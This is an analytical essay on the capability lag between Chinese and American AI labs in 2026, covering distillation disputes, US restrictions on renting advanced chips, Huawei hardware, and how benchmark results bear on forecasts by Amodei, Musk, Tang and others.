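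Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to hold back China's progress. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of distillation too. Alibaba did not answer the newspaper's questions.

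Both sides have a commercial interest, but there is some evidence from elsewhere. Reuters reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job adverts and concluded that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. In its denial, Moonshot did not claim that it had never done this. Even if a lab trains on Claude's outputs, most of its progress could come from something else.

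The volumes are large enough to matter. Epoch AI, following Lambert, assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would come to 230 billion tokens, more than 50 times the text that DeepSeek used to distil R1. But more exchanges don't reliably produce a better model. Anthropic counted over six times as many from Alibaba as from Moonshot, yet Moonshot has the better model. Results also depend on which model is being distilled. In one ten-day period, the vast majority of nearly 300,000 requests from Moonshot went to Claude Opus models, which rank below Fable.

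Lambert doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese labs keep up. The Interconnects post on GLM-5.3 points instead to reinforcement learning, which needs training environments and systems to run them. Collecting another model's answers supplies neither. The post also reports that American data companies sell training environments to Chinese labs, perhaps sometimes the same ones American labs use, though the size of this trade is very uncertain. If the trade is large, a shortage of specialised data in China will hold the labs back less than Qian's account suggests.

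Lambert's other explanation is faster release. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Lambert thinks this is likely the largest single reason that Chinese labs appear to stay at the frontier. Faster releases would shorten the lag between public models without saving any compute.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) takes a similar view. It describes frontier models' outputs as an excellent starting point for teaching a model to reason, but not as the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback if labs could no longer distil frontier models. It expects independent labs to suffer most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Followers could also distil open models, which Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what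 performance uplift it gives* suggests may be easier. That would help weaker Chinese labs more than Moonshot, which already has the strongest open model.

By November there was some evidence against this relaxed view. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, better defences at Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. One source said that Moonshot had started distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Neither the delays nor the switch would make sense if distillation hardly mattered. Still, the report doesn't give the length of the delays, and a lab may find it easier to blame an American rival than to admit that training went badly.

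Epoch AI's guess and Lambert's view differ less than they seem to. A threefold saving would save about four months for a lab whose methods improve quickly, which is a lot in this race, but most of the lab's ability would still come from its own pre-training and reinforcement learning.

### The American rule on rented chips

American rules had barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced Nvidia chips, but the companies could apparently still rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as a result.

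A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre anywhere in the world needs American permission before using covered chips to give a Chinese-headquartered company more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Linked data centres that share work count together, so a lab can't stay under the limit by spreading one training run over several of them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

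The limit is low for a lab at this level. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them perform about 8 × 10²³ in a month. At that rate, a pre-training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than 15 months, and a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would take about five.

The rule's full effect will come later. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, which the department will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule is open for comment until 19 January, so it could change. But companies have already reacted. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian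 data centre. Tom's Hardware cites a report of spare capacity in the region.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. One source in The Business Times says the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all foreign access, because the capacity available in China couldn't make up for the loss. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might come out around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has looked for more capacity in Europe, but the American rule applies there too.

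Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but was already behind schedule when the rule took effect. One source blamed the delay partly on defences against distillation and said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November the company instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size.

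These two cases are consistent with what Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA. Chan expects defences against distillation to affect post-training, and so the smaller releases of the coming months. He expects limits on rented chips to affect mainly the large pre-training runs that produce new flagship models.

Longer intervals between releases lengthen the forward lag even if a lab keeps improving at the same pace. A lab that becomes able to match a target at a random point between two releases will wait half an interval on average before it publishes a model that does so. Doubling the interval from six months to twelve therefore adds three months to the average wait. Upgrades such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came three months after Kimi K3, can shorten the wait if better post-training is enough to reach the target.

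### Huawei's chips

China's main alternative to renting Nvidia chips is Huawei's Ascend series. According to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, the Ascend 950DT, due at the end of 2026, would reach 1 petaflop (10¹⁵ operations a second) in an 8-bit format that developers use for training. Nvidia's R200, due at the same time, would reach 17.5 petaflops. Huawei plans to reach 2 petaflops in early 2027, but its chip for 2029 would still be less than half as fast as the R200.

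Chris McGuire, a former US official, explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, so China could in principle make up for slow chips by using many of them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, which on paper equal about 9,100 R200s. That is over 100 times the limit in the American rule on rented chips, so a domestic cluster of this size would matter a great deal to a Chinese lab.

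However, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the company couldn't make enough of these chips to meet even Chinese demand. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Export controls also cut it off from the best foreign memory chips.

Training is also harder to move to new chips than running a finished model. In 2025, DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips (Semafor, *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure*, 2025). A year later, leading Chinese labs still trained mostly on Nvidia chips and used domestic ones mainly to run their models. DeepSeek's new chips are also for running models.

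Even so, when labs serve customers on Huawei chips, they free up more Nvidia chips for training. Huawei chips might help reinforcement learning more directly, because much of its compute goes into generating attempts, which is similar to running a model for customers. Huawei chips can therefore shorten Chinese labs' lag even before anyone trains a frontier model entirely on them.

The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems could sustain long training runs. He considers Moonshot and Alibaba more dependent on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to build systems around its chips. These differences matter for any forecast about China as a whole, because only one lab has to succeed.

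### What the restrictions could add to the lag

The catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of these effects. The table assumes that the target model took ten times as much compute as the Chinese lab has today, that methods become ten times as efficient each year, and that distillation, where available, cuts the compute needed by a factor of three.

| Chinese lab's compute | Wait with distillation | Wait without distillation |
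|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 4 months | 8 months |
| Stays constant | 6 months | 12 months |
| Halves at once, then stays constant | 10 months | 16 months |

Losing distillation adds four to six months. Losing the growth in compute adds two to four months, and also losing half the existing compute adds another four months. Nobody has published how much of Moonshot's compute is abroad, so the bottom row is only an example of what a lab that depends heavily on compute abroad might face.

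The top row covers about the same range as most measured lags of 2026. This makes the assumptions plausible but doesn't confirm them, because other combinations would fit as well. The right-hand column may also be too optimistic, because some estimates of the yearly efficiency gain already include distillation, and methods might improve more slowly without it. If the yearly gain were fivefold instead of tenfold, the 8 months would become 10 months, and the 12 months would become 17.

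These waits apply to a fixed target. The gap to the moving frontier will grow if American labs add compute faster than Chinese ones. In April, before the new rule, Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap had not changed much, and that this was why the capability gap had not changed much either. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production.

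Lambert, by contrast, is surprised that the best closed models did not pull further ahead over the same period, given how much more compute their makers had (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026). But the arithmetic at the start of this section predicts a constant lag if the ratio of the two sides' compute stayed about the same, however large the absolute difference, and a longer lag only if the ratio grew.

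### When AI speeds up its makers' research

Stronger models can help their developers build the next ones by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. A leading lab has better models for this and can run more copies of them, so it could pull further ahead even if the compute gap stayed the same. In April, Epoch AI thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

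Trailing labs get part of the benefit of AI-assisted research because they can use the leaders' public models. According to Exame, Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude for research on reinforcement learning and model architecture. But trailing labs can't use models that the leaders keep to themselves, so an American lab that withholds its best model for four months gets four months of research with it before anyone else. Trailing labs also have fewer chips for testing the ideas that AI models produce.

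The effect could be real but hard to detect. Suppose AI assistance makes the leader's methods improve 15-fold a year while the follower's improve 10-fold. A tenfold gap in effective compute becomes 15-fold after one year and about 22-fold after two. If the follower's compute triples every year, the forward lag grows from 8 months to 9.6 and then 11, about a month and a half each year. Kimi K3 alone cut China's measured lag by 2.7 months in a day, so it would take several years of releases to distinguish such a trend from noise.

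A growing gap in points would be weak evidence, since a faster frontier widens it even when the lag in months is constant. A forward lag that keeps growing after the follower has had time to speed up too would be better evidence. This lag should be measured between the dates when labs finish their models, not when they release them. Research inside the leading labs would also have to produce larger efficiency gains than before, not just more code.

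Chip restrictions should also widen the gap in 2027, which will make the effect of AI-assisted research harder to test. Comparing labs could help separate the two effects. A shortage of rented chips should hurt Moonshot and Alibaba more than Z.ai and DeepSeek, and shouldn't hurt American labs at all. AI-assisted research should make every lab that lacks a top internal model fall further behind, including the weaker American ones.

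Two other advantages could produce a similar pattern. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning has made data from real use more valuable for training, which favours companies whose coding agents have many users. He also expects Chinese open-weight labs to face funding difficulties first, perhaps as early as late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. But if models improve mainly by learning from users, Z.ai's practice of releasing models within days would let it start collecting that data sooner.

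## How the forecasts made in 2026 have turned out

By early December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on two general indexes and on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If those measures define "Fable level", Tang Jie was right and Elon Musk was too cautious. Dario Amodei's forecast is harder to judge because it was about Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. The most direct comparison with that model is a hacking test that Anthropic ran, in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

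Two other forecasts came from trend lines. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot or Z.ai would reach 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the estimated score of Mythos Preview, in late December. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026), the founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended a different trend line and projected that an open-weight model would match the best closed one on 3 December.

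| Forecast | Target | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, April | Capabilities of Mythos Preview | Mid-October 2026 to mid-April 2027 | Still running; probably true for coding, unsettled for hacking |
| Musk, June | "Fable level" | January to March 2027 | Came true early on general and coding measures |
| Tang, June | "Fable level" | Sooner than Musk's date | Came true on the same measures |
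| scaling01, July | 161 on the ECI | 23 December (Moonshot), 31 December (Z.ai) | Still running |
| Dborin, about June | Best closed model on one index | 3 December 2026 | Missed |

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 6.5 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 4.5 months after Fable 5 came out. Indexes of public models mostly leave out Mythos Preview, so comparisons have to use Fable 5 instead, which is probably a little weaker. In July, scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview at 161 on the ECI and Fable 5 at 160, and thinks Anthropic's extra safety training slightly lowered Fable 5's scores. A Chinese model that only just beats Fable 5 may therefore still be behind Mythos Preview.

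| Measure | Fable 5 | Best Chinese score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, September version | 50 | 55 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 323 to 336 | 337 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 44.5% | 67.2% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| DAYJOB: Finance | 18.3% | 17.0% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| ECI, September data | 162.5 | 157.3 (Kimi K3) |

The first row compares scores from different months, but they apparently come from the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 53 points each in September, and both still had 53 when Willison (2026) reported Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 55 on the day it launched. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi, with 58. The range in the second row follows from Raschka's comparison. Fable 5 had already reached the 323 points scored by Amazon's Ergo, but Fable 5.1 was the first closed model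 to reach Kimi's 337.

Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 itself, and its Progress Index draws on all the tests it runs, according to its *AI Trends*. Kimi's large gain on Terminal-Bench therefore probably raised its general score too, so these results aren't independent confirmations.

Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Kimi K3 mostly in work where an agent takes many steps. Besides its large improvement on Terminal-Bench 4.0, it gained 15 points on AutomationBench, a test of business software tasks, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). It gained only 5 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 2 points each on tests of physics and scientific programming.

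Some evidence also comes from longer projects, where Chinese models had been weakest in June. Moonshot gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 51.7% on SWE-Marathon, against 46.3% for Opus 5.5 and 42.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot combined its own runs with other people's, and the runs used different agent software. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so a lead of 5.4 points is about one task. The result makes it unlikely that Kimi K3.1 Pro falls far behind on every long project, but it doesn't show that the model is better than Opus 5.5.

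Results on two tests by the data company Surge AI are less favourable. One of them, sudo L7, is on the company's *DAYJOB* page and has 60 programming tasks in which an agent must choose a design, spot hidden risks and recognise when correct code should not be shipped. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%, only 4.5 points more than Kimi K3. Fable 5.1 scored 32.2% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so on this test Kimi trailed Anthropic and OpenAI but not every American lab.

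Raschka's index puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at the level of Fable 5.1. On Surge AI's finance test, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 17.0%, far below Fable 5.1's 36.5% and close to the 18.3% scored by Fable 5, a model almost three months older.

### Hacking

Amodei made his forecast while talking about cybersecurity, so hacking scores are arguably the fairest way to judge it. Willison quotes Anthropic's results on 100 tasks chosen at random from an internal benchmark. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

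Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 was below Mythos Preview on this test. But if each model had one try per task, GLM-5.3 succeeded four times and Mythos Preview six, a difference that chance could easily produce. A tester would need roughly 1,900 trials per model to have a good chance of telling a true success rate of 4% from one of 6%. The improvement over GLM-5.2 is easier to believe because other testers had also found GLM-5.2 well behind the leading models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 less capable at hacking than Opus 4.8, and significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

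Z.ai's own figures compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a different model of the same class. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Both results are more credible because Z.ai published the unfavourable one too.

The lag measured on indexes is longer than the 4% and 6% might suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. That puts it level with the closed frontier of January or February if the lag is counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, or of mid-March to mid-April if it is counted from the date of the analysis. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the later period, so the lag alone doesn't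 show whether GLM-5.3 matched it.

The hacking lag may have shortened during the year. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't contradict this, since the two organisations use different tests.

### Amodei, Musk and Tang

For coding, Amodei's forecast looks accurate. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about a week after his six-to-twelve-month window opened, and it beat Fable 5 by 23 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a large enough lead that it would still be ahead of a slightly stronger Mythos Preview. For hacking, if a score of 4% is close enough to 6% to count as a match, GLM-5.3 reached it in August, 4.2 months after the announcement and two months before the window opened. Otherwise, Chinese labs have until mid-April 2027 to match it within the window.

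On a strict reading, one model would also have to match Mythos Preview at everything. So far, the best coding evidence is about a Moonshot model and the best hacking evidence is about a Z.ai model. The newspaper's paraphrase of Amodei leaves unclear whether a single developer had to replicate all of Mythos's capabilities.

Musk's date was at least ten weeks too late on the general and coding measures. On hacking and the ECI, his forecast remains open until the first quarter of 2027. Tang's shorter estimate was more accurate, thanks in large part to Moonshot, a competitor. GLM-5.3, from Tang's own company, was within the margin of error of Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in August, but it trailed Fable 5 by 6 points (44 to 50) on the Intelligence Index and scored 11% in finance, compared with 18.3% for Fable 5. Moonshot's model still counts because the question to Musk was about China.

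In May, David Sacks made the narrower prediction that Chinese models would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months. This also looks right, since GLM-5.3 succeeded on tasks where earlier models had always failed. But "advanced" is so vague that almost any improvement would have fulfilled the prediction.

Matt Sheehan forecast that Chinese labs would match a model 6 to 18 months after its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on most of these measures sooner than that, 4.5 months after Fable 5's release. Counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, it took 6.5 months, which is just inside Sheehan's range.

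### The projection of 161 on the ECI

The 90% interval around scaling01's date for Moonshot runs from 7 November to 22 February, and the one for Z.ai runs from 24 October to 21 April, so neither lab is late yet.

The target has risen since July because Epoch AI refits its scores. A Chinese model would now need about 162.8, rather than 161, to close the gap that scaling01 measured between Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview. Fable 5's score rose from 161 in June (ProPakistani, 2026) to 162.48 by September.

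Kimi K3 scores 157.33 in the September data, so Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to score about 5.5 points higher. That is possible, since Kimi K3 scored 5.7 points above Kimi K2.6, which came out three months earlier. The Progress Index also suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached that level, because it places the model between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, lists Fable 5.2 at 174 on the ECI. Interpolating between the two Fable models' scores gives Kimi K3.1 Pro an ECI of roughly 162.5 to 166.

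That conversion probably overstates Kimi K3.1 Pro's ECI. The ECI includes hard mathematics, and The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, while some American models solved close to 90%. If Kimi K3.1 Pro improved as little in mathematics as it did in physics, its ECI may have risen by much less than its score for agentic work. Epoch AI also warns that the ECI may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because their developers may train harder for benchmarks.

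A score of 163 or more for Kimi K3.1 Pro would mean that Moonshot reached the target two weeks before the start of its 90% interval, and that the projected date was too late. If the score is lower, a later model would have to reach the target. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, may also have reached it.

### An open-weight model at the frontier on 3 December

For each month, Dborin used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to calculate the backward lag of the best open-weight model. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. A straight line through the monthly values reached zero around 3 December 2026, about six months after Dborin wrote.

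For the forecast to come true, an open-weight model had to score at least as high as the best closed one on that index, on or around that date, and none did. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on 4 December. On the Progress Index, the model was 93 days behind on 3 December itself. Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, released two days earlier, was 177 days behind.

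The forecast had looked much better in October. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, it was only three points behind Opus 5.5, which was a month old. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was about six weeks. Then Artificial Analysis revised the index and three American labs released new flagships. A lag of zero can last only until the next closed model is released, so predicting it for a particular day was always risky.

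A straight line is also the wrong shape for this quantity. A backward lag can't be negative, but the line would have reached zero on 3 December and gone below it the next day. A shrinking lag has to flatten out unless open-weight models take the lead, in which case the lag to measure is how far the closed models are behind them.

Dborin knew that the line might mislead, and repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across them was almost constant, at just under five months. The lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two in coding, but had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks. The constant average was the better guide overall, since the three-month lag that Raschka measured in December is closer to five months than to zero. For software agents, the coding result was more useful because it fits the one-month lag between Opus 5.5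 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### Why the same model can pass and fail

A forecast that China would match Fable 5 by July could be judged right or wrong, depending on which of Kimi K3's early results is used. In July, Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of website code based on people's preferences, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. If the points work like chess ratings, people would choose Kimi's page over Fable's about 57% of the time. But Kimi K3 solved fewer than half as many of the hardest FrontierMath problems as the best American models did.

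Post-training is a likely cause of these uneven results, because it helps most on tasks that a computer can check. In July, thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind overall, closer in post-training and further behind in pre-training. The additional post-training for Kimi K3.1 Pro also brought uneven gains.

An index turns such a profile into one number, and its weights decide the result. In Moonshot's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 5.4 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on SWE-Marathon and 25.2 points behind on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing. An index made of these two tests would put Kimi ahead only if SWE-Marathon had a weight of more than

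25.2 / (25.2 + 5.4) = 82%

Kimi does poorly on the version of the Intelligence Index used in December partly because one of its nine tests is Terminal-Bench Science.

The choice of index can reverse a long-term forecast. On the same day and from the same releases, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but never on the ECI. Moonshot alone was projected to pass Anthropic on the Intelligence Index in February 2027. That projection may now be impossible to check against the original trend. Globaia stopped using the index in November because version 5 had new scores for only the newest models, so it no longer connects to the old trend.

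A forecast that Chinese labs will match Mythos-class models comes true at the first match if any one test is enough, but only at the last match if it requires several. The first match happened months ago, and the last still hasn't happened.

### What a forecast has to fix in advance

A testable forecast names the target model, its reasoning setting, and the tests to be used. It also names the test versions, because revising a test can double a gap. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found that choosing private tests instead of public ones can add about four months to the lag.

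Someone without a stake in the answer should run both models, with the same number of attempts and the same budget. The forecast has to give a margin within which scores count as equal. It also has to specify which release date counts, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was available to customers 12 days before anyone could download it. Finally, it has to give a numerical probability, because "probably Q1" could mean 55% or 90%.

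A probability makes it possible to score the forecaster afterwards. A common method is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% gets 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so false confidence is expensive. The score means little for one forecast but a lot over fifty.

For Claude Fable 5.2, a forecast could be worded like this:

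> There is a 40% probability that, by 9 August 2027, a lab headquartered in mainland China will release a model that scores at least 368 on version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which was Fable 5.2's score on 3 December 2026, and no more than five percentage points below Fable 5.2 on Surge AI's sudo L7. Artificial Analysis and Surge AI run the tests. On sudo L7, both models get three attempts at each of the 60 tasks, with at most 10 million tokens per attempt, at the highest reasoning setting open to the public. The score is the average over all attempts. The Chinese model counts as released on the first day any member of the public can use or download it. The forecast is void if either company withdraws its test or doesn't publish both scores by 9 September 2027.

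The deadline is nine months after Fable 5.2 came out, which is the middle of Amodei's range. Terminal-Bench 4.0 would be a poor test because the forecast might already be true there, since Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Artificial Analysis's run and Fable 5.2 isn't in the top three. sudo L7 leaves much more room for improvement. The margin is five points because two equally good models would typically differ by about that much by chance over 180 attempts each.

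The first condition is more likely than not to be met. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 31 points short on the Progress Index, and the frontier rose by about that much, or somewhat more, in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. A Chinese lab that kept up this pace from October would meet the condition in February or March 2027.

The ECI gives a later date. Fable 5.2 scores 11.5 points above Fable 5, twice the gain expected in five months at the frontier's usual 14 points a year. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is at Fable 5's level and Chinese models gain 14 points a year, they need ten months to match Fable 5.2, until late August. They might go faster, because the frontier may have sped up. Globaia cites an assessment by METR in which Anthropic's models went from gaining about 15 points a year to about 29. Limits on rented chips could slow Chinese models down.

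The second condition is harder to meet. Moonshot's last upgrade added only 4.5 points on sudo L7, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 15.5 points behind Fable 5.1, which is older than the target model. Without the second condition, 60% would be a reasonable probability for the same deadline.
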